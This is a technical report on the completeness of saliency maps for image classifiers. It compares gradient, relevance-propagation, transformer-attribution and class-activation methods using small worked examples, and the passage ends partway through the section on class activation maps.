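# Completeness of saliency maps for image classifiers: model-specific and model-free methods compared

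## What a saliency map claims, and what completeness can mean

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one prediction by an image classifier, a trained neural network that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. The map is usually displayed as a heat map over the image. Vision scientists use the same term for maps of where people look first, but a classifier's saliency map describes the classifier, regardless of where people would look.

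A saliency map can be right about everything it marks and still leave something out. If a classifier labels a photograph "husky" because of both the dog's face and the snow behind it, a map that marks only the face omits the snow. Researchers discuss this problem as one of completeness, but that term has at least three technical meanings, and a map can satisfy one of them exactly while failing another.

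### From pixels to a class score

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, reaches the network as 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. The network itself is a chain of functions, or layers, in the notation of Akhtar (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*. The first layer turns the pixels into an array of intermediate values called activations, the next layer transforms those, and so on, each with weights that training has fixed. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit zₖ. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one,

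pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

and the classifier reports the class with the highest probability.

A saliency map explains a class score, written f(x) for an image x, which is the model's output for one class either before softmax (the logit) or after it (the probability). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit, while *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability. The choice can change which parts of the image count as relevant. For example, a patch that lowers the "wolf" logit and leaves the "husky" logit unchanged raises the probability of "husky", so it is relevant to the husky probability but not to the husky logit.

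Every method compared here takes a classifier, an image and a class, and returns a signed number for each location in the image. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "attribution operator". The number is the location's relevance score, or attribution. A positive score marks evidence for the class, and a negative score marks evidence against it. The class is normally the predicted one, but a user can choose any other. Papers also call a saliency map an "attribution map" or "importance map", and Akhtar treats these terms as synonyms.

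Saliency maps of this kind are post-hoc explanations, produced by a method that works on a finished model and leaves it unchanged. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review for pathologists, notes that the explanation is therefore an output of that method and may not match the model's reasoning. The maps are also local explanations, since each concerns one prediction on one image. A map for one husky photograph does not show how the classifier treats huskies in general.

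A saliency map describes the model, so an outline of the object cannot settle whether the map is right. Annotators can draw a box around a dog, but not around the evidence the classifier uses. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that this evidence is internal to the model and need not coincide with the annotated region. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a cabbage butterfly whose map also marks pixels on the leaf, and they acknowledge that the leaf may contribute to the prediction. A saliency map should therefore be judged by its faithfulness, meaning its agreement with what the model computes, so it can rightly leave out half the dog if the classifier ignores that half.

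### Access to the network, and the question a score answers

A model-specific, or white-box, method reads the network's gradients, activations or weights. A model-free method, which most papers call model-agnostic or black-box, submits chosen images to the network and uses only the outputs. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction. Other authors add that a model-specific method suits only particular architectures. The plain gradient would be hard to classify under that definition, because it needs access to the network but works on any differentiable one.

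Someone who reaches a classifier through a web service can use only model-free methods, which tend to be slow. Removing pixels one at a time takes as many runs of the network as there are pixels, and Stefani and colleagues put this at up to several hours per image. A gradient map takes a single backward pass. Model-free methods also cannot distinguish between two networks that return the same output for every possible image but differ internally. Sundararajan and colleagues show that some model-specific methods can give such networks different maps.

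A method's access to the model does not determine what its scores measure, however. The gradient, for instance, measures sensitivity, the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes slightly. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses two investments to show how sensitivity differs from contribution. Let capital after ten years be C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar. Yet the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that sensitivity is measured in units of output per unit of input, while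 contribution is measured in units of output. In a regression example, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that plain gradients gave every linear effect a relevance of about one, so they did not show how each feature had affected the particular prediction.

Questions about contribution need a comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For an image, the comparison is with a baseline b, an input or fill value that stands for missing information, such as black, blur or an invented background. One can then ask how to divide the difference f(x) − f(b) among the pixels, how much the score drops when one region is removed, or which pixels are enough to keep the predicted class when the baseline replaces all the others. There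 are both model-specific and model-free methods for answering each question.

| Question | With access to the network | From outputs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: how much would the score react to a slight change? | Gradient | Change each pixel slightly and rerun the network |
| Division: what part of the score belongs to this pixel? | Integrated gradients, which accumulate gradients between baseline and image | Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many orders of adding regions |
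| Removal: what does the score lose without this region? | Average gradient while the region fades to the baseline | Occlusion, which covers the region and reruns the network |
| Sufficiency: which pixels are enough to keep the class? | Masks that the model's gradients help to find | Search over masked images |

The removal row holds an exact equality, which Ancona and colleagues write out. For a single feature i and a baseline of zero,

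f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ as xᵢ runs from 0 to its actual value).

A model-free method obtains the left side from two runs of the network, and a model-specific method obtains the right side from gradients. The two results are equal because both methods compute the same quantity. Other methods are more loosely related. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) finds that many methods are based on the idea of removal, including layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, although these two pass scores backwards through the network and never cover a pixel. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) shows that six existing methods, with different kinds of access to the model, all explain a prediction as a sum of effects, one per feature.

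Some methods combine model-specific and model-free features. Extremal perturbation, which looks for the region of a given size that best preserves the class score, alters only the image but uses the model's gradients to guide the search. Akhtar nevertheless classifies it as model-agnostic. Using gradient descent doesn't by itself show whether a method is model-specific or model-free. Haddad and colleagues also use it, but they apply it to the scores in the map and treat the classifier's outputs as constants, so their method needs no gradient of the classifier and remains model-free.

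Maps that divide the score can still address different questions. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates maps that address "why this class?" from contrastive maps that address "why this class and not that one?", which give little weight to features the two classes share. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) arranges methods by the size of the change they consider, from the infinitesimal change behind a gradient to switching a feature off. Methods that use small changes need no baseline but reveal little about the effect of a feature's absence. Methods that use large changes address that more natural question, but their results depend on the value that replaces the feature. Sarpong and Commey count five such choices behind a map, including what it means for a feature to be absent and what the image is compared with, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution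 method." That seems right, so two maps of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong.

### Three meanings of completeness

**The completeness axiom.** The oldest of the three meanings is a requirement on the total. If a₁, …, aₙ are the relevance scores of the n pixels, then

Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(b).

Completeness requires a saliency map's scores to add up to the class score of the image minus that of the baseline. Authors also call this property efficiency, conservation, local accuracy or summation-to-delta, depending on their research tradition. If the baseline's class score is close to zero, as Sundararajan and colleagues report for black images, the map's scores add up to nearly the whole class score of the image.

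The completeness axiom fixes the sum of the credits but not how they are divided among the variables. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues compare a method that gives all the credit to x₁ with one that gives each variable ½. The credits add up to 1 in both cases, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the methods "somewhat subjective". The baseline can affect both the total and its division. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), both variables have changed and share a credit of 1. With baseline (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, so it must receive all the credit, although the model and the prediction are the same.

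Sundararajan and colleagues claim little for the completeness axiom, calling it a sanity check that the accounting is "somewhat comprehensive". Haddad and colleagues show that any map whose scores do not sum to zero can be made to satisfy it by multiplying every score by (f(x) − f(b)) / Σ aᵢ. This works even for a map that rates every pixel the same. They add that several methods without the property do well in tests of faithfulness, and conclude that the axiom is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. *Not All CAMs Are Complete* calls completeness "the Key to Faithfulness" in its subtitle. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a correct total carries some information when it follows from the way a method computes its scores, but none when someone imposes it afterwards. Haddad and colleagues themselves keep a stricter form of completeness, in which the scores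 inside each of many subregions should come close to the model's response when only that subregion is visible.

**Coverage.** The everyday sense of "complete" is closer to a second definition, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*. Let U be the set of pixels the model uses, each with some amount of predictive information, and let M be the set of pixels the map marks. Then

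coverage = (information in the pixels that are in both M and U) / (information in all of U).

Li and colleagues call this ratio completeness. They pair it with soundness, the share of assigned relevance that falls on pixels in both M and U. Suppose the model uses three regions holding 5, 3 and 2 units of information, and a map marks the first two and an irrelevant corner. Coverage is 8/10. If the corner received a quarter of the relevance, soundness is 3/4. Coverage means little without soundness, because a map that marks the entire image has a coverage of 1.

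The obstacle is the set U. Li and colleagues concede that the true information of each pixel is inaccessible because finding it would require a full understanding of the model, so they compare methods indirectly, by the accuracy that remains after the marked pixels are removed. The formula also assumes that information adds up pixel by pixel, which is doubtful wherever two regions give the model the same information.

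Some measures called "completeness" are easy to confuse with coverage. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) measures how far a map's values are from the correct ones at the pixels that influenced the class score. A map that marks every relevant pixel but gives them the wrong strength therefore scores lower, even though its coverage is perfect. *ConEx* (2026) includes a test, on bird images, of whether a map highlights every part in a minimal set sufficient for the class. If several such sets exist, the test uses the one that the map matches best.

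**The complete pixel set.** Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define completeness for a set of pixels, without relevance scores. Write keep(S) for the image in which a masking value replaces every pixel outside the set S, and hide(S) for the image in which it replaces every pixel inside S. Then:

- S is sufficient if the model gives keep(S) the same class as x.
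- S is necessary if the model gives hide(S) a different class from x.
- S is complete if it is both sufficient and necessary and no smaller set inside S is both.

A sufficient or necessary pixel set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it has the same property. An image may have several minimal sets of different sizes. All of them depend on the masking value, since a set that is sufficient when the other pixels are replaced with black may not be sufficient when they are blurred.

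Kelly and Chockler note that saliency research already used "completeness" in another sense. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) call a map complete if the model's output can be recovered from the map and the image together. That output includes the model's confidence, whereas a complete pixel set guarantees only the class, so it can omit pixels that contribute to the score. Suppose one region adds 0.6 to the class score, another adds 0.3, and the class is kept as long as the score stays above 0.5. The first region is a complete pixel set because it keeps the class on its own and the class is lost without it. The second region is left out, although it supplied a third of the score. Kelly and Chockler call such pixels "adjustment pixels" and also give a stricter definition that requires the original confidence.

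### Two small models

These differences are easy to check by hand with two functions of two patches. Let x₁ and x₂ be the visibility of each patch, from 0 (replaced by the baseline) to 1 (as in the image). The image is the input (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0).

- The either-patch function is min(1, x₁ + x₂).
- The both-patches function is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Visible patches | Either-patch function | Both-patches function |
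|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only one, whichever it is | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The either-patch function represents a classifier that recognises a car from a wheel or a headlight and gains nothing from seeing the other. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used a small network with this behaviour to illustrate saturation, the state in which an input has already had its full effect. The both-patches function represents a classifier that needs both the wheel and the headlight. It equals the product x₁x₂ of Sarpong and Commey when each patch is either fully visible or fully hidden. As both patches fade in together from the baseline, the either-patch function reaches its maximum at the halfway point and stays there, while the both-patches function stays at zero until halfway and then rises.

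A map for the either-patch function could give the first patch a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The scores sum to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0), so the map satisfies the completeness axiom. Its coverage is only ½, because the two patches have identical roles in the function and must hold equal amounts of information. The map would fully pass the sufficiency test in *ConEx*, since one patch is a minimal sufficient set. A map that gives each patch a score of 3 covers both patches but violates the axiom, because its scores sum to 6 instead of 1.

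For the pixel sets, suppose the classifier reports the class whenever the score exceeds ½. Under the either-patch function, each patch alone is a sufficient set, but only the two together form a necessary set, because hiding one does not change the classifier's output. Under the both-patches function, each patch alone is a necessary set, and only the two together are sufficient. For both functions, the complete pixel set consists of the two patches.

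In the either-patch function, each patch is enough by itself, and neither is needed as long as the other is there. In the both-patches function, each patch is needed and neither is enough alone. A full explanation would have to convey this difference, because someone who wanted to change the prediction would need to hide both patches in the first case but only one in the second. Yet for both functions, the axiom requires a total of 1, full coverage means marking both patches, and the complete pixel set is the same. A map could therefore be complete in all three senses without letting its reader tell which of the two models produced the prediction.

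## How gradient and relevance-propagation methods score pixels

Training a neural network relies on backpropagation, a procedure that starts from the output and works back through the layers, multiplying derivatives as it goes, to find how each weight affected the result. The same procedure can leave the weights alone and carry on to the pixels. Almost every method in this section is a version of it. The methods differ mainly in what they do at the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns its input z into max(0, z). Each of the two example functions needs only one such unit:

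either-patch = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

both-patches = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A reader can therefore check the scores below by hand.

### The plain gradient

The simplest method uses the gradient itself as the map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

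f(x) ≈ w·x + constant, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀.

One backward pass computes w, the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. A colour pixel has three entries in w, one per channel. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three, so their map shows how strongly a pixel affects the score but not in which direction.

At (1, 1), the gradient of the both-patches function is (1, 1), but the gradient of the either-patch function is (0, 0) because that function is saturated there. This saturation problem leaves the either-patch function's map empty, although the two patches produced the whole score.

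Simonyan and colleagues noted a different gap when they used their maps to locate objects, warning that a map "might capture only the most discriminative part of an object". They therefore used the map only as a starting point. They built a colour model of the object from the brightest 5% of pixels and one of the background from the dimmest 30%, then used a segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest. Missing part of an object is only weak evidence about a map's coverage, since a faithful map need not include the whole object.

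### Guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps tend to look noisy, and two well-known methods reduce this noise. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) changes the backward pass at each ReLU to show which image structures activate a neuron deep inside a network. Let z be the ReLU's input during the forward pass, and let g be the signal from the layer above during the backward pass.

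- Ordinary backpropagation passes g on where z > 0.
- An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, passes g on where g > 0.
- Guided backpropagation passes g on only where both are positive.

The extra condition blocks signals from neurons that lower the activation of the unit under study. The pictures become much sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient.

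Guided backpropagation can also block evidence for the class. At (0.3, 0.3), well below saturation, the either-patch function has a true gradient of (1, 1), so both patches raise the output. In the one-ReLU version, they do this by lowering the activation of a unit that is subtracted from the output. Guided backpropagation discards the signal of −1 that reaches this unit, so both patches score 0. At (1, 1), the method gives (0, 0) for the either-patch function, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out for their equivalent network, and (1, 1) for the both-patches function.

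SmoothGrad leaves the backward rule alone and averages its results. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, allowed that the scattered bright pixels might be real, since a network could depend on them, but they suspected the derivative. They moved in small steps from one image to another that a person could not tell apart from it. The classification stayed correct throughout, yet the partial derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They therefore average the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

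M(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂f/∂x, evaluated at x + noiseₖ.

Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues also evaluated the maps visually, and in a random sample of 200 images they found them more coherent than plain gradients. Coherence here means that the highlights fell on the object, so it does not measure faithfulness.

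SmoothGrad also introduces noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, so the average includes gradients at images that cannot exist, and estimates the resulting share of noise at up to about 12.6%. The averaging also doesn't solve saturation. At (1, 1), the noise reaches the sloping part of the either-patch function only if it lowers x₁ + x₂ by more than 1, which happens in about one copy in 5,000 with 20% noise on each patch. The scores therefore stay very close to (0, 0) for the either-patch function and (1, 1) for the both-patches function.

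### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients takes in the whole route from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues fade the image in along a straight line and accumulate the gradient on the way. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the either-patch function, each patch has a gradient of 1 until α = ½ and 0 from then on, so the integral is ½. In the both-patches function, the gradient is 0 until α = ½ and 1 afterwards, and the integral is again ½. Integrated gradients therefore gives (½, ½) for both functions.

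The scores satisfy the completeness axiom, and the proof is short. Let g(α) = f(b + α(x − b)) be the class score along the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives Σᵢ IGᵢ on the right and g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(b), on the left. This requires f to be continuous and to have a gradient almost everywhere, as networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers do.

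In practice, a sum over m points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. With too few points, saturation distorts the scores again. For example, with five points at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only the first two fall on the slope of the either-patch function, so each patch receives 0.4 instead of 0.5. Users can detect this error with the completeness axiom, because the scores total 0.8 instead of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed integrated gradients with few steps, along with the plain gradient, as methods that can miss important features because of saturation.

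Paths other than the straight line also satisfy the axiom. If the first patch fades in completely before the second one starts, the either-patch function gives (1, 0) and the both-patches function gives (0, 1), and both maps have the correct total. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, which requires that two inputs with the same role and the same values get the same score. They prove that no other single path guarantees this. Their broader claims of uniqueness have not held up. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, cite published counterexamples and prove new versions with additional axioms. One of these axioms rules out negative scores when raising an input can never lower the output.

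It is less clear how often saturation matters in trained classifiers. Sundararajan and colleagues blame it for gradient maps that focus on irrelevant features, such as their map for a photograph of a fireboat. On handwritten digits, however, Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient multiplied by the input, and they infer that saturation is uncommon on that data. Digits are an easy case with little redundancy, so the result may not hold for photographs.

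### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, treats the class score as a quantity to hand back from layer to layer. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a constraint and offer several rules that meet it, at least approximately. In their basic rule, let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ its weight to neuron j in the next layer, and cⱼ the bias of neuron j, a constant that the neuron adds to its input. The input to neuron j is then zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + cⱼ. If neuron j has relevance Rⱼ, it hands neuron i the amount

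Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

The output neuron starts with relevance R = f(x). Each neuron i below it adds up the relevance it receives from the layer above, then distributes that total to the layer below by the same rule. Without biases, the fractions aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ sum to 1, so each neuron passes on all the relevance it received, and the relevance in each layer sums to f(x). Bach and colleagues call this conservation. At the pixels, it is the completeness axiom for a baseline with a class score of zero.

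Biases break the equality, because the relevance that neuron j passes to its inputs sums to Rⱼ(1 − cⱼ/zⱼ). In the both-patches function at (1, 1), the unit has z = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Each patch receives 1, and the bias of −1 accounts for the surplus. In the either-patch function, the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant 1 in front of it receives all the relevance and the patches receive (0, 0).

The plain gradient gives the same scores because, in networks built only from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. The rule therefore has the same saturation problem. Bach and colleagues mention that one can spread a bias's share over the inputs. Doing so evenly at each layer changes both results to (½, ½), so whether the patches of the either-patch function appear at all depends on how the bias is handled.

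The basic rule has another weakness: when zⱼ is close to zero, the fractions can become enormous. One remedy adds a small stabilising term to the denominator, which absorbs part of the relevance. Another handles positive and negative contributions separately. In its extreme form, the z⁺ rule, only positive contributions count:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ (aₖwₖⱼ)⁺ × Rⱼ, where (·)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero.

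This rule produces clean maps, and other methods, such as deep Taylor decomposition, use it too.

Bach and colleagues say that conservation guarantees neither a unique map nor a meaningful one. For example, they describe a rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, even for inputs that count against the prediction.

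### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces derivatives with finite differences. It runs the network on the image and on a reference image, which plays the part of the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation changed. A linear layer gives each of its inputs credit equal to its weight times its change. At a ReLU, the rescale rule multiplies the credit by

(change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input).

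These multipliers combine from layer to layer as derivatives do, so a single backward pass is enough. The scores sum to f(x) − f(b).

In the either-patch function, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is ½. In the both-patches function, the input rises from −1 to 1 and the output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is again ½. Each patch scores ½ in both functions, as with integrated gradients.

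That agreement depends on how the functions are written as networks. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks with the same output for every input:

max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂)) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂)).

For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) in the first network and (2, −1) in the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) in both. Each map sums to the correct total of 1.

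The rescale rule can also give no credit to an input that the function depends on. Shrikumar and colleagues write min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), the ReLU outputs 0, just as it does at the reference (0, 0), so the rule passes no credit through it and x₁ gets all the credit. Their RevealCancel rule instead applies the positive and negative changes to the ReLU's input one after the other, in both orders, and averages the effect of each, which gives each input a score of ½.

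The difference appeared in a network trained on artificial DNA sequences, where one task required two short patterns to be present together. The gradient times the input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule all occasionally missed one of the patterns. Applying RevealCancel in the network's fully connected layer corrected this.

Shrikumar and colleagues also show that scores depend on whether a method explains the logit or the probability. In their example, a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns x₁ + x₂ into a probability. The reference input is (0, 0), which gives a probability of 0.5. At (50, 0), the first input gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100), each input gets only 0.25, because the two share the same rise from 0.5 to nearly 1, so the first input's score halves even though its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain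 the logit.

### Backward rules that lose the class

A map can satisfy conservation exactly even when it no longer depends on the class. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace this to the z⁺ rule, under which each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. The last layer, which decides between classes, can then change only the overall scale of the map, and software removes that difference when it normalises maps for display.

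Suppose, for example, that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to its counterpart in the layer below and 40% to the other neuron in that layer. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1).

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

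The total is 1 in every row, so no relevance has gone missing, but after three layers the two maps are almost the same.

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to measure the effect in a small six-layer network and in VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two standard convolutional classifiers. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random vectors, propagated these backwards and compared the directions of the resulting vectors. For nearly all the modified rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. They also compared maps for the correct class with maps for a randomly chosen class, using an image-similarity index where 1 means identical. The affected methods scored close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

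DeepLIFT was the only modified rule that did not collapse. In its linear layers, positive relevance can influence negative relevance and vice versa, which prevents the collapse. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT collapsed too. The basic LRP rule did not collapse either, but they count it as a gradient method because it is equivalent to the gradient times the input. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM (which builds its map from a late layer's activations) are also unaffected because they do not modify the gradient rule.

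Combining rules only partly helps. A common combination uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. With this combination, the maps for VGG-16 responded to the last layers, but those layers could only brighten or dim whole areas, not change which details stood out within them.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) explains why such maps nonetheless look convincing. It shows that guided backpropagation, the z⁺ rule and two related methods all filter out terms that would make the map less like the image. For a network with one hidden layer, random weights and enough units, Zheng and colleagues prove that the map approximates the image itself. They conclude that these maps display the input information behind a decision and do not score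 the inputs. That conclusion is generous, at least for the random network, which has learned nothing about the image. A near-copy of the image would have high coverage but low soundness.

### Vision transformers

Most of these rules were designed for convolutional networks, which multiply activations by fixed weights. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector called a token. Its attention layers compute a weighted average over all the tokens for each token, using weights that the network recomputes for each image. Other layers process each token separately or normalise its values, and skip connections add each block's input to its output.

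Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, uses the attention weights as relevance scores. It averages each layer's weights over the parallel attention heads, adds an identity matrix for the skip connections, and multiplies the matrices of successive layers. The result estimates how much each patch contributed to the token that the classifier reads at the end. The calculation does not depend on the class, so rollout produces one map for all classes. It also ignores computation outside the attention weights. Sundararajan and colleagues had already raised this objection to attention in an older type of network, where information could also travel by other routes.

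Transformer Attribution, by Chefer and colleagues (2021), makes rollout specific to a class. Before multiplying the layers together, it weights each attention matrix by its LRP relevance and by the gradient of the chosen class, and keeps only the positive part. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) uses the same kind of rollout but first filters out the relevance from attention heads it classifies as unimportant.

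Carrying LRP all the way back to the patches is harder because the ordinary rule, gradient times input, creates relevance in attention layers and destroys it in normalisation layers. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. For y = a·v, the rule assigns y to each factor, or 2y in total. A normalisation layer gives the same output when all its inputs double (apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant), and for any such function, gradient times input sums to zero.

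According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions also applied LRP rules only within the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the layers that process tokens separately.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) has its own rules for attention and normalisation layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses an efficient form of it that still takes only one backward pass. This form multiplies the input by a gradient whose local derivatives are altered at the nonlinear, attention and normalisation layers.

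Later research has focused on what these rules miss and on making them easier to apply. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient". A transformer receives each patch's position as well as its content, and a map of pixel content has no natural place for relevance that belongs to position. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) addresses the work of writing rules for each new architecture. Its method, DynamicLRP, passes relevance backwards through the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software records when it runs a network. The paper calls DynamicLRP model-agnostic because it does not depend on one architecture, but it still needs the network's internal operations, so this report classes it as model-specific.

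*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises the question of whether LRP scores agree with the effect of removing one input at a time. LRP can diverge from leave-one-out without being wrong. In the either-patch function, removing one patch leaves the score unchanged, yet a sensible division of the score gives each patch ½. Much of this recent work concerns language models and forecasting rather than image classification. Vision transformers share the relevant layers, so the rules should carry over, but that does not establish how well the resulting maps cover what an image classifier uses.

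### What each method leaves out by construction

Some omissions result from a method's formula, regardless of the network or image. The table lists these omissions next to the scores at (1, 1). Each function is written with one ReLU.

| Method | Either-patch function | Both-patches function | Left out by construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Features whose effect has saturated |
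| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Saturated features, and any effect that reaches a ReLU as a negative signal |
| SmoothGrad | almost (0, 0) | almost (1, 1) | Features that stay saturated under the added noise |
| LRP, basic rule | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | Saturated features, pixels with value zero, and the share that biases absorb |
| Integrated gradients | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | Pixels equal to the baseline |
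| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | Pixels equal to the reference, and effects through units whose output did not change |

The z⁺ rule omits negative contributions and, in deep networks, most of the information that distinguishes one class from another. Attention rollout produces the same map for every class.

Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's score by xᵢ − bᵢ, the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero. This gap is easy to overlook because the scores still have the correct total. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for maps multiplied by the input. If black has the value zero, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. With a white baseline, integrated gradients could highlight the ball, but the background would score zero. A zero for the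 ball is defensible relative to a black baseline, since replacing black with black changes nothing, but a reader who takes the map as a record of everything the classifier used will conclude that the ball played no part.

No method in the table shows how pixels work together. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of integrated gradients. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT cover both patches but give the two functions identical maps. The plain gradient gives them different maps, but one is blank. Someone who had both the gradient and the integrated gradients could tell the functions apart. The integrated gradients would show that the patches share the credit in each function, and the gradient would show that fading one patch slightly lowers the score only in the both-patches function.

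## How class activation maps locate evidence

The methods in the previous section trace scores back to the pixels. Class activation maps trace them only to a late convolutional layer, whose output is a coarse grid of detected patterns. They score each cell of that grid and enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the image. For one family of networks, the cell scores account exactly for the class score. However, a single cell can depend on most of the image, so even these scores do not show which pixels mattered.

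### Feature maps and CAM

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter responds to one pattern and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. A high activation in a cell means that the pattern is present around the corresponding place in the input. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps, each with 14 by 14 cells.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, for networks with a particular ending. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and one fully connected layer computes the logit of each class as a weighted sum of those averages. Let Aᵏ(i, j) be the activation of feature map k in cell (i, j), wₖ its weight for the chosen class, and Z the number of cells. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because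 it hardly affects classification, which leaves

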